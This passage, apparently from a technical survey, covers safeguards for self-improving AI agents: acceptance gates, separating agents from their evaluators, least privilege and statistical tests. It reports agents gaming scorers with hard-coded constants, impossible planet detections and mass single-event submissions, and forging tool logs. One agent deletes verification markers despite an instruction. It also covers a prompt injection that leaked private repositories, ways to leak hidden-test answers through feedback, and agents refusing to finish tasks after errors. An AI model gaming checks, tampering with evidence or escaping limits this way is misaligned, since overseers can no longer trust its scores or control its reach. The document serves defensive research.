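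The gate worked as Ganesan had designed it, but one decision is little evidence of how often it would be wrong. It ran each task only once, so the small gain could be noise, a problem that later sections take up. The old version already had a perfect score on the held-out tasks, so the new version could not improve on it. The lessons came from mathematical and machine-learning research, while the test tasks included a file parser and a packing problem. The gate could therefore show that the lessons made ordinary programming more expensive, but not whether they made the research better. All the discoveries came from the original genome, and Ganesan writes that there is not yet evidence that the machine improves itself on these problems.

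### Wrong scores behind an intact boundary

The agents gamed Ganesan's scorers four times, usually in their first round. One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. Agents cut the parameter count from five to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. Another task was to find a larger quantum error-correcting code. The scorer gave partial credit for near misses, so an invalid code of size 25 scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 for a valid code of size 24.

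The other two cases came from a search for planets, which dim a star slightly when they pass in front of it. Agents reported dips in brightness of 500% to 1,200%, and the scorer accepted them even though a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent wrote in its notebook that single events still earned unlimited credit, and submitted 240 of them.

The agents could do all of this without touching the kernel. The scorers ran exactly as written, and the rules were at fault. In two of the four cases the agents disclosed the loophole, once in a notebook and once when asked about risks for a reviewer. Ganesan recommends reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect gaming, which works as long as agents remain this open.

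Hidden tests gave only limited protection. When Ganesan rescored one of the gamed planet catalogues under stricter rules, its public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and its hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. The agents had never seen the hidden data, but lax rules had inflated the hidden score too. Problems with exact answers have no hidden data, and the kernel runs the same verifier again.

Hidden tests are more useful against solutions that fit only the visible cases. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and accepted seven. The agent under test saw a public score, while the system accepted or rejected each rewrite based on a private grade from held-out data. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that failed on the private grade had beaten the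 current version on the public score. If the system had used the public score to decide, it could have accepted them.

Srikanth and colleagues hid the private grade only from the agents under test. The agent doing the rewriting could read the grades of all earlier versions and adapt to them. Four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run are therefore better evidence of real progress. On these, the final agent matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years.

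They also measured gaming on a type of task that the run had not used, writing fast code for graphics processors. They counted a program as gamed if it ran more than 2% faster in an isolated test but then crashed in real model training or kept less than half of the speedup there. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although nothing in the loop rewarded a lower rate. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites had helped. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) reports that 73.8% of other agents' attempts to speed up graphics code improved the visible score without improving the real result, as did 46.8% of their attempts on algorithm problems. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks.

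A scorer can also be wrong when no agent is gaming it. Ganesan ran the Infinity Machine three times with no human help after the start. In this mode, an agent chooses the problem and writes the scorer, and three checks replace human approval. The kernel runs the scorer on examples with known answers, a second agent tries to get invalid solutions past it, and a third agent checks the final result without seeing the scorer. In the first run, the second agent found that the record to beat was out of date, which prevented a false claim of discovery.

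In the second run, all three checks missed a reversed scoring scale. The task was to find a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order. The record is 180 comparisons. The score should have risen from 0 at 186 comparisons to 1 at 175, but the agent that wrote the scorer entered the two ends in the wrong order. The record therefore scored about 0.45 instead of 0.55, and a record-breaking network of 179 comparisons would have scored only 0.36.

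The kernel had checked that the scorer counted correctly, but not that fewer comparisons earned a higher score. The agent that attacked the scorer assumed that they did. Another agent, which wrote the final report, noticed that two figures disagreed but did not find the cause. The error did no harm because no agent found a network of 179 comparisons. If one had, the machine would have treated it as worse and never reported it. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, and now proposes to check that better examples receive higher scores.

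Ganesan saw no agent try to read the hidden tests or escape from a sandbox, but did not systematically audit the traces (the records of what the agents did). Ganesan therefore calls the result "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate".

### Evidence that the agent can alter

Even a sound evaluator gives wrong scores if the agent controls the evidence. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip on an object is slipping. The robot could edit the program that checks the grip, or move the camera so that the slip is out of view. Write-protecting the program prevents the edit but doesn't stop the robot from moving the camera.

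Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. After a long session, the underlying model sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as plain text without running the tool, which led to the forged log of passing tests that Sakana AI described. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault.

Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each, it could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and, if it avoided them all, a second point for using tools every time it called the model. They hid the checking functions from the agent because they had found that gaming was more common when it could see them.

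Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 without gaming the check. Its ancestors had improved how tool use was recorded and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect the model's fault, which remained uncorrected.

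The agent could modify the code that produced evidence for the checking functions, so it did not need to read or edit the functions themselves. A gate based on the score would have ranked this agent above the honest one. The Infinity Machine avoids this particular weakness because its kernel records tool use itself, in line with Babcock and colleagues' requirement that an agent have no control over its logs. The missing markers show that an instruction to the agent cannot replace this protection. The protected part has to include the whole path from the agent's action to its score.

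### People, hidden channels and faulty safeguards

An agent is useful only if people use its output, so some information has to cross the boundary. In Lampson's terms, the output is a legitimate channel, with people at the other end. Babcock and colleagues point to informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and persuaded people playing its guards to let it out, even though they had a financial reason to refuse. These were role-plays between humans, so they don't measure how often an AI would succeed, but they show that a guard's determination to refuse is weak protection.

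A self-improving agent can influence its reviewer without such a dramatic conversation, for example when the reviewer approves a change after reading the agent's own summary. Ganesan's agents could not publish anything, and Ganesan personally took every outside step, such as posting results. The value of this rule depends on how carefully the person checks the work. Restricting the agent to a few yes-or-no answers would be much safer, but would make it useless for writing software.

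Hidden channels can also carry information from the evaluator to the agent. If an agent learns only whether each of its changes passed, it receives at most one bit of information per change. After 80 changes, it could know the answers to up to 80 yes-or-no questions in a hidden test. If it also sees a score with three decimal places, each change can reveal about ten bits. Developers can limit this by reporting less or by replacing the hidden tests periodically. Limiting feedback also matters for the result of Moser and colleagues, whose gate fails because a proposed change can depend, directly or indirectly, on the gate's decision. If developers hide the gate's code, the agent cannot copy it, but it can still learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones.

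The protected part is also software, and it has bugs. A fault in Ganesan's kernel kept the lessons of the first 16 runs out of the system's memory until Ganesan fixed it. On the chip task, the simulator at first produced no output, and the kernel read an error count from the wrong stage of the design process. These bugs did not favour any candidate, but a person had to read the logs to find them.

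Bugs are more dangerous where the protected part has to handle material from the agent. A scorer has to open the agent's files and often run its code, so a flaw in the scorer can give the agent a way in. Babcock and colleagues mention images that exploit flaws in the software that displays them. Ganesan scores solutions in a second sandbox, which reduces this risk because a compromised scorer would still not have access to the rest of the kernel. Tight permissions help for the same reason. A small protected part is also easier to inspect and, at least for the isolation software, perhaps to verify mathematically.

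### Agents that maintain their own evaluator

Developers will want agents to work on evaluators too, because good tests are hard to write and old ones become too easy. But an evaluator written by an agent can be very bad. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a simulated robot experiment in which one run saved a success checker written by the agent. Of the 699 later attempts that the checker marked as successful, 91% had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Testing a new checker on outcomes it helped select would be circular, so the developer needs a source of judgements that the agent cannot rewrite, such as protected raw measurements or human review.

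*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that improves coding agents together with the AI reviewers that help score them. The system divides the search into periods and freezes the reviewer within each one. At the end of a period, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from two reviewers are not comparable. The code that runs the search and computes the scores stays fixed throughout.

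The anchor limits how much worse a new reviewer can be than the one it replaces. Suppose each reviewer's estimated accuracy on the anchor is within η of its true accuracy there, and the system picks the reviewer with the highest estimate. The new reviewer's estimate is then at least as high as the old one's. Since each estimate is off by at most η, the new reviewer's true accuracy on the anchor can be at most 2η lower than the old reviewer's. If η is two percentage points, for example, accuracy falls by at most four points per replacement.

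On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The coding agents also had to pass the benchmark's own tests, so the result shows that a changing reviewer can be useful alongside a fixed standard, not that it can replace one. The guarantee also covers only what the anchor measures, so if the examples contain no security flaws, a reviewer that ignores security can win. The coder and the reviewer are not fully independent either. In that run, 83% of the accepted changes altered code that both use, so one mistake could affect both the work and its assessment.

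Even a helpful repair can weaken the separation between an agent and its evaluator. In the AIDE² run, one task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The agent added a patch that prevented this, and Srikanth and colleagues welcomed its choice to repair the fault when it could have exploited it. But a patch that changes how a scorer treats failures could also conceal them, and a gate that checks only the resulting score cannot distinguish repair from concealment. Some of Ganesan's agents responded more safely when they found a broken checking tool in their sandbox. They worked around it and reported the fault, leaving the repair to Ganesan.

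Human control of the repair does not make the evaluator independent of the agent. Ganesan wrote the kernel and the scorers with Claude's help, and the agents they judged were also based on Claude models, so the agents and their evaluator could share a blind spot. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests scoring the same candidates with several versions of an evaluator, which would show how a revision changes the choice among them. It also describes an evaluator that rewards finished tasks but overlooks permission violations, and may therefore accept an unsafe repair. Write protection would preserve that flaw. Separation can ensure that an agent's score comes from the evaluator its developers chose, but the agent will keep exploiting any fault in that evaluator until someone outside the loop finds it.

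## Least privilege and the limits on what an agent can reach

Separation puts boundaries around an agent, but a useful agent has to cross some of them to read code, run programs or change a live system. The principle of least privilege is a guide to which crossings to allow. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that programs and users should have only the privileges their job requires. An accident or error then does less damage, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

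Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline's booking system. A reservation clerk can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name the clerk supplies. A boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline may withhold the list from reservation clerks so that a police request for it goes to the right manager. Both clerks work inside the same system, so a boundary around it would not give them different permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder use "complete isolation" to mean that no information or control can pass between compartments. Where isolation is incomplete, someone has to decide what may pass and who may send it.

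### Levels of access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting site GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (code project) its user can open. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two reading tools in that repository. The extra access is a risk, since a malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led one agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

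A developer can narrow this access at several levels:

- The tools the agent sees. The assistant could have two tools instead of 40.
- The times when it may call them. Its token could expire at the end of the task.
- The arguments it may use. The reading tools could accept only the name of the one repository. Many existing permissions are coarser than this, and a permission to send email usually does not restrict the recipients.
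- The data that comes back. A tool could return the text of each issue without the email address of the person who reported it. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose creating a short-lived agent for each task and passing it only the personal data that the task requires.
- The authority it may delegate. If the assistant asks a second agent to summarise a file, that agent needs no right to edit the file.
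- The time, money and computing power it may use. The spending limits in the Infinity Machine's kernel are an example.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check permissions at every tool call, because an agent chooses its actions as it goes along. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. The paper also recommends starting from no access and adding what is necessary. If a developer forgets to grant a permission, somebody notices because the agent's work stops, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

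### The reachable set

Enforced permissions limit the harm an agent can do. A state is the contents, at one moment, of every computer and account that matters. The reachable set consists of all states that can be reached from the current one through any sequence of actions the agent's permissions allow, together with anything other programs and people might do in response. The outcome always lies in this set, so the harm cannot exceed that of the worst state in it.

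The system starts in a state that belongs to the set. From any state in the set, every permitted action leads to another state in the set, and the enforcement blocks all other actions, so the system never leaves the set. This proof does not depend on the agent's goals, its intelligence or how often it has rewritten itself, which makes the bound valuable against a capable agent that works against its limits.

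The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the enforcement must cover every route by which the agent can act. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa consider this the most demanding condition, because a tool may hold a password that nobody has recorded. Second, the analysis must include every relevant response by other programs and people. Third, the agent must be unable to change its own permissions, or the analysis must treat each such change as another action.

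Least privilege limits which outcomes an agent can cause, but it does not show how likely each one is or separate the good ones from the bad. An agent with permission to edit payment software can break that software without exceeding its permissions. Least privilege also does not stop an agent from gaming a test by permitted means, or prevent slow drift in the quality of its work.

Combining two permissions can also let an agent do things that neither permission allows alone. For example, an agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send data out.

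### An edited library and an automated build

Suppose that a company lets an agent edit a shared library, a piece of code that several of its programs use. The agent has no access to the company's live service or its customer database. It also lacks the deployment credential, a secret key that allows its holder to replace the software on the live service. An automated build, the program that turns new code into working software, does hold this credential. A change to the library has the following effects:

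1. The agent edits the library, as its permissions allow.
2. The build fetches the new code and runs it as part of a test. If the credential is available during the test, the new code can copy it.
3. If the test succeeds, the build uses the credential to install the new code on the live service.
4. The live service runs the agent's code with its own permissions, which include reading and changing customers' records.

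The reachable set therefore includes the live service and the customer database, although the agent itself can write only to the library.

A reviewer who considers the permissions one at a time would probably approve them all, because programmers normally edit libraries, the build needs the credential to install software, and the service needs its database. The danger comes from combining the permissions. Security researchers call a program in the build's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

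*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that permission reviews can also miss gatekeeping, the power to approve what others do. Suppose the agent cannot edit the library but can approve other people's edits. It has no access to anything sensitive, yet it decides which code reaches the live service. If a second agent writes the edits, the two together can replace the live software, which neither could do alone.

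The company could run the test in a separate program without access to the credential. This would prevent the theft in step 2, but the build would still install the agent's code in step 3. Requiring a person to approve each installation would help more. The live service would stay in the reachable set, because the person might approve a bad change, but the agent could no longer reach it without a person's approval.

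Self-modification follows the same pattern as this example. An agent writes new code for itself inside a sandbox. If the code passes the acceptance gate, the new version runs with whatever access the company gives its working agent. A bound that covers only the sandbox doesn't account for that access.

With 40 tools there are more than 100 million sequences of five calls, too many to review one by one. An analyst can instead draw a graph of which programs influence which others, and search it. In Parisel's version, an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

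Parisel keeps an arrow only if its potential influence reaches a threshold that the company chooses. For shared files, Parisel measures influence as the distance, in the company's structure, between what one agent writes and what the other reads. This measure can exclude important arrows. If the agent writes only to the library and the build reads only the library, the distance is zero, so any threshold above zero removes the arrow, even though the build can change the live service. Parisel intends the graph for finding configurations that deserve attention. For a worst-case bound, an analyst would have to keep every arrow.

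The search becomes much harder if programs can grant permissions to each other. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in the 1970s that whether someone can ever acquire a particular permission is then undecidable in general. Restricting the system so that the programs and their permissions are fixed avoids this problem, because an ordinary graph search can then give an answer. An analyst who is unsure about a link can assume it can be used.

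### Unneeded power in practice

Excess permissions would matter less if agents left them unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, but three had more power than necessary. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager, either through the personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or by writing directly to the employee database, which bypasses the checks. The three less powerful tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

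Six of the eleven agents used an overly powerful tool in more than 30% of the scenarios, even though at least one ordinary tool remained untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

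General safety training did not reliably help. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of choosing overly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to prefer less powerful tools. This worked better, although Qwen3-8B still chose overly powerful tools in 27% of the scenarios.

An easier measure is to show the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models with labels such as "administer, cost 9/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios with premature use of a powerful tool fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of this drop came from the agent delaying its use of a powerful tool until it had tried each ordinary tool once,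 although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have succeeded. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, raising the share of tasks this model completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

A low rate of misuse can also hide a failure to do the work. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This behaviour is safe, but a company that needs the task done may respond by giving the agent more access.

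These rates come from simulated tools and artificial choices, so they do not predict how often agents misuse access in real work, and newer models may do better. They show that an agent's restraint varies with its model, its instructions and whether it runs into errors. Training and labels make an agent less likely to take a harmful path but do not change what it can reach. To limit that, a developer has to remove the tool or block the call.

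Official guidance increasingly calls for such enforcement. The 2026 Singapore Consensus followed an international meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It puts least privilege first among its ten principles for managing agent risks. It advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity. It also advises companies that deploy agents to require new authorisation for anything beyond the task, and cloud providers to supply isolated environments. Guidance from Singapore, the United States and China broadly agrees on the principle but is not yet enforceable regulation.

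Ordinary software practice is far from this standard. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which include automated builds like the one above, had more permissions than they needed. An agent that can edit the code in such a workflow may therefore gain access that nobody meant the workflow to have.

### New tools and more capable versions

A self-improving agent changes after its developers have set its permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe a mild form of this problem, which affects any agent. A company approves an agent to read a calendar, and someone later connects it to email or payments. The agent can now do much more, although nobody has released new code. They recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes.

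When an agent writes its own tools, the effect on its access depends on where the limits are enforced. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine already had a command line, so the better file editor its descendants wrote gave them no new access, because the same sandbox limited both tools. A connection to an outside service is different because it usually comes with its own credential, which lets the agent reach states it couldn't reach before.

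Enforcing permissions by tool name would fail if an agent can edit its tools. An agent allowed to use "read_file" could change that tool so that it also deletes files. The protected part of the system therefore has to check the operation itself, at a level below any code the agent can modify.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by their flexibility in seven respects, including memory, tools and workflow. The most flexible agents keep memories between sessions, use arbitrary tools and decide their own sequence of steps. Each kind of flexibility gives an attacker more ways to attack the agent. Self-improvement tends to make an agent more flexible, because the agent can save lessons as lasting memories and write tools that nobody chose in advance.

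A more capable version can also do more with the same permissions. Suppose a harmful outcome requires ten correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right half the time succeeds in about one attempt in 1,000. A later version that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60% of attempts. The reachable set included this outcome for both versions, but the old version's harmless record is a poor guide to how the new one will behave.

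An analyst's map of what an agent can reach also leaves out software flaws that nobody has found, which the agent could exploit to go beyond its permissions. A weak agent will probably never find such a flaw, but a stronger one might, so the same gap in the map becomes more dangerous with each improvement. Time limits also become less effective as the agent gets faster. An agent that works ten times as fast can do ten times as much damage in an hour, while a limit on the number of records it may change stays equally strict.

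### The cost of tight permissions

Tight permissions also prevent useful work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer can list the permissions an app needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent learns its purpose from a user's request. If a user asks it to comment on a particular issue on GitLab, a code-hosting site, it needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, it needs different access. By then it has read text from strangers, which could influence any request it makes for more access. Clearing its context would be safe but would lose useful information. The problem is even harder for research agents, because nobody knows beforehand which data or software a discovery will require.

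Asking a person to approve each extension does not work well either. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa report that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who approve nearly everything are unlikely to examine each one closely. Zhang, Su and colleagues add that people often refuse to adopt burdensome security controls or switch them off, so a rule that is too strict may protect nothing.

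The main reply to these objections is to adjust permissions automatically to the task. Under the "elastic" scheme that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose, an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily gain more, within limits its owner sets. Fixed code outside the agent grants the extra access and deducts it from a budget that refills slowly. Writing uses more of the budget than reading, and repeated requests increase the deduction. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations of access, however much of the budget remains. For example, no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside.

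In their illustration, the budget holds 600 units and refills at five units per minute, while write access to one repository uses at least three units per minute. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 900 units in an hour, enough for write access to at most five repositories for the whole hour. The agent cannot exceed this limit as long as all its access passes through the code that grants the loans. In a simulated attack, the agent received a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the ceiling prevented it from publishing anything. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to illustrate the scheme and have not tested it on real agents.

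They also acknowledge that the budget limits exposure, not harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds. Actions that can't be undone therefore have to be banned or individually approved. Fixed code also has to decide whether to grant access. Christodorescu and colleagues warn against using a language model as the enforcer, because even a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests lets some through. If each refusal were independent, an agent that tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

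Elastic permissions are a good answer to the dilemma for an agent that forgets everything between tasks, but the ceiling can fail for a self-improving agent. The ceiling depends on a record of the kinds of data the agent has seen during a session, and it relies on the agent's memory disappearing when the session ends. A self-improving agent could read private data in one session, save some of it in its own code or notes, and publish it in a later session, when the record is empty again.

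A developer could close the gap by attaching the session's restrictions to every self-modification that came out of it. After enough sessions, however, nearly every version would inherit nearly every restriction, and the agent could do little. The alternative is to calculate the reachable set from the whole envelope, across all future tasks and versions, instead of from the agent's current access. If the company wants its agent to maintain a live service, the envelope has to include that service. Serious harm is then possible within the bound, and the company has to rely on the acceptance gate to keep out versions that would cause it.

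## Statistical tests before a self-modification is adopted

The simplest acceptance gate runs the new version of an agent on some tasks and adopts it if it scores higher than the current version. This works tolerably for a single change but becomes unreliable over a long search, because scores depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% and the test has 50 tasks. Its score will typically be off by about seven percentage points. If the agent proposes 40 changes that have no effect, and each version is tested on a separate set of 50 tasks, the best of the 40 will score about 65% on average. A loop that keeps the highest score would record a 15-point gain due entirely to luck.

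A stricter gate adopts a change only if chance alone would rarely produce such a good result. With the usual error rate of 5%, a useless change passes one time in 20. If 40 useless changes are tested independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Such a false adoption does not improve the agent and may make it worse.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how the simple rule behaves in agents that rewrite their own prompts. The agents used small language models to solve school mathematics problems. They adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, although no large improvement was available. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no gain, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points over the run.

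### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires with a statistical certificate. Their gate limits the chance of a false adoption over the agent's whole history instead of for each change separately. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on ordinary development tasks.
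2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the design of the test.
3. Before it sees any results, the gate reserves part of a fixed error budget for this attempt.
4. It runs both versions on the same newly drawn tasks and records the difference in score on each. This pairing removes the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks.
5. It adopts the candidate only if the differences are strong enough evidence of a gain. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent. The reserved part of the budget is gone either way.

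If the total error budget is δ, attempt number k may use an error rate of α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the error rates of the first K attempts add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K+1)]. This total approaches δ but never exceeds it, so the agent can make any number of attempts within this budget.

The theorem states that the probability of ever making a false adoption is at most δ. The proof is short:

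1. Take attempt k and everything that happened before it. The candidate and the incumbent are already fixed, so it is settled whether the candidate is a real improvement, although nobody knows the answer.
2. If the candidate is not an improvement, the test adopts it with probability at most α_k. If it is an improvement, a false adoption is impossible. The probability of a false adoption at attempt k is therefore at most α_k.
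3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. The probability of any false adoption is therefore at most α_1 + α_2 + α_3 and so on, which is at most δ.

The proof does not require the attempts to be independent. That matters because a self-improving agent learns from earlier results, and its next proposals depend on the changes already adopted.

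If the score and the distribution of tasks stay the same, it also follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change raises the agent's true average score. This guarantee is weaker than the original Gödel machine's, which compares a rewrite with everything the machine might find by searching longer. The certificate compares only two versions, so it does not show whether a better one could easily have been found. The gate can still miss real improvements, so the guarantee does not conflict with Moser and colleagues' proof that no gate can be both sound and complete.

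The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

- The test tasks are new random draws from the declared distribution, and the agent cannot choose its candidate after seeing them. A gate may draw repeatedly from one fixed pool of tasks, but the certificate then covers only that pool.
- The test follows its own stopping rule. If the design fixes the number of tasks, nobody may add more after a disappointing result.
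- Every attempt counts against the budget, including failed and interrupted ones, and restarting the program does not reset the count.
- The score and the mix of tasks do not change. A new scoring rule needs a new argument.
- The gate installs exactly what it tested. A certificate for one trained model does not cover the script that trained it, because the next run of the script may produce a worse model. To certify the script, each observation would have to be a separate training run.
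- The agent cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, all of which belong to the protected part.

### Controlled experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a problem so small that they knew every true score. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves and can change only the number of intervals it divides each curve into. Its score is the share of curves for which its error stays within a tolerance. They ran each gate 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes per run. Every gate except the one that rejects everything first screened each change on eight tasks.

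| Gate | Runs with a false adoption | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Further test of each change at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The further test eliminated false adoptions but required about nine times as many paired tests. An ordinary 5% limit on each change did as well as the shared budget. With a stricter tolerance, screening alone also produced no false adoptions and all three active gates finished at 61.0%, so the extra tests gave no benefit.

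The shared budget reduced false adoptions in a simulation where 30% of the proposed changes had no effect and the rest helped or harmed by known amounts. A false adoption occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the shared budget, and in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs with a 5% limit on each change. Even the higher rate is far below 87%, the chance of at least one false adoption if all 40 changes in a run had no effect and each independently had a 5% chance of passing. The rate was lower because only about 12 of the 40 changes had no effect, screening removed about two-thirds of those, the test erred less often than its limit allowed, and harmful changes almost never passed.

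Almost all the false adoptions that the shared budget prevented were of changes with no effect on the measured score. The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gain was small, the Statistical Gödel Machine adopted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 under the per-change limit. A developer who cares only about the measured score is therefore worse off with the shared budget. The budget is easier to justify if a change that does nothing for the score may do harm elsewhere.

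The third experiment used a real learning system, an image classifier that could continue its training at different learning rates. In the first round, the candidate beat its parent by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the parent was right on 954. The gate adopted the candidate, and the next candidates started from the adopted model. The second round's candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but in the test it won 401 draws and lost 405, and the gate rejected it. On 12,804 images kept aside until the end, that candidate was only 0.04 points better than its parent. The apparent gain had been mostly noise, which the gate is meant to catch. Two decisions are too few to estimate how often the gate would err over a long run.

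### How many tests a change needs

A gate can keep its error rate low by rejecting everything, so in practice it matters how much evidence the gate needs to accept a real improvement. Wu and colleagues derive a sufficient sample size for a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to stray from its true value.

Let μ be the true gain, n the number of paired tests, α the error rate allowed for this attempt and β the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. Each difference in score lies between −1 and 1. For a useless change, the average difference exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n) with probability at most α, so the gate accepts a candidate only above that line. For a real gain, the average falls more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) below μ with probability at most β. The gate therefore accepts the improvement with probability at least 1 −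 β if μ is greater than the two margins together. Solving for n gives:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of two percentage points, 2/μ² is 5,000. With a total error budget of 5% and an 80% chance of accepting the improvement, α for the first change is 0.025, the two roots are 1.92 and 1.27, and the square of their sum is about 10.2, so the test needs about 50,900 pairs. For the hundredth change, α is 0.05/10,100 and the test needs about 113,500 pairs. The size of the gain matters much more than the change's place in the sequence, since halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs.

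The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each agent on at most 200 tasks during its search. By this formula, 200 pairs are enough for the first change only if it gains about 32 points, slightly more than the system gained on SWE-bench in 80 rounds. This does not undermine the system's overall result, because its loose gate never required each child to be better than its parent, but scores of this kind cannot be used to certify individual changes.

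The formula gives a large enough sample for one cautious test, but other tests may need far fewer pairs. One alternative counts only the tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. If the new version alone succeeds on 6% of tasks and the old version alone on 4%, the gain is again two points. By the usual normal approximation, about 2,000 pairs are then enough for the first change and about 7,000 for the hundredth.

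Even 2,000 pairs may take a lot of computing time. The image classifier processed 25,000 pairs in about half a minute, but an agent that repairs software can easily spend ten minutes on a task. At that speed, 2,000 pairs take 28 days of computing, which a company can spread over many machines, and 50,900 pairs take almost two years.

If the number of observations per change is capped, the shrinking error budget makes the gate more likely to reject real improvements. In one calculation with at most 512 noisy observations per change, the gate had a 28.7% chance of accepting a particular improvement at an error rate of 5%, but only a 4.6% chance at the rate left for the tenth attempt. No test could have exceeded 14.6% at that lower rate with so little data. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under conditions which include this simulation, the expected number of adoptions over an infinite run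 is finite, so the gate eventually stops accepting changes even though the agent keeps proposing them. A developer can avoid this by gathering more evidence for later changes, but restarting the budget would void the guarantee.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

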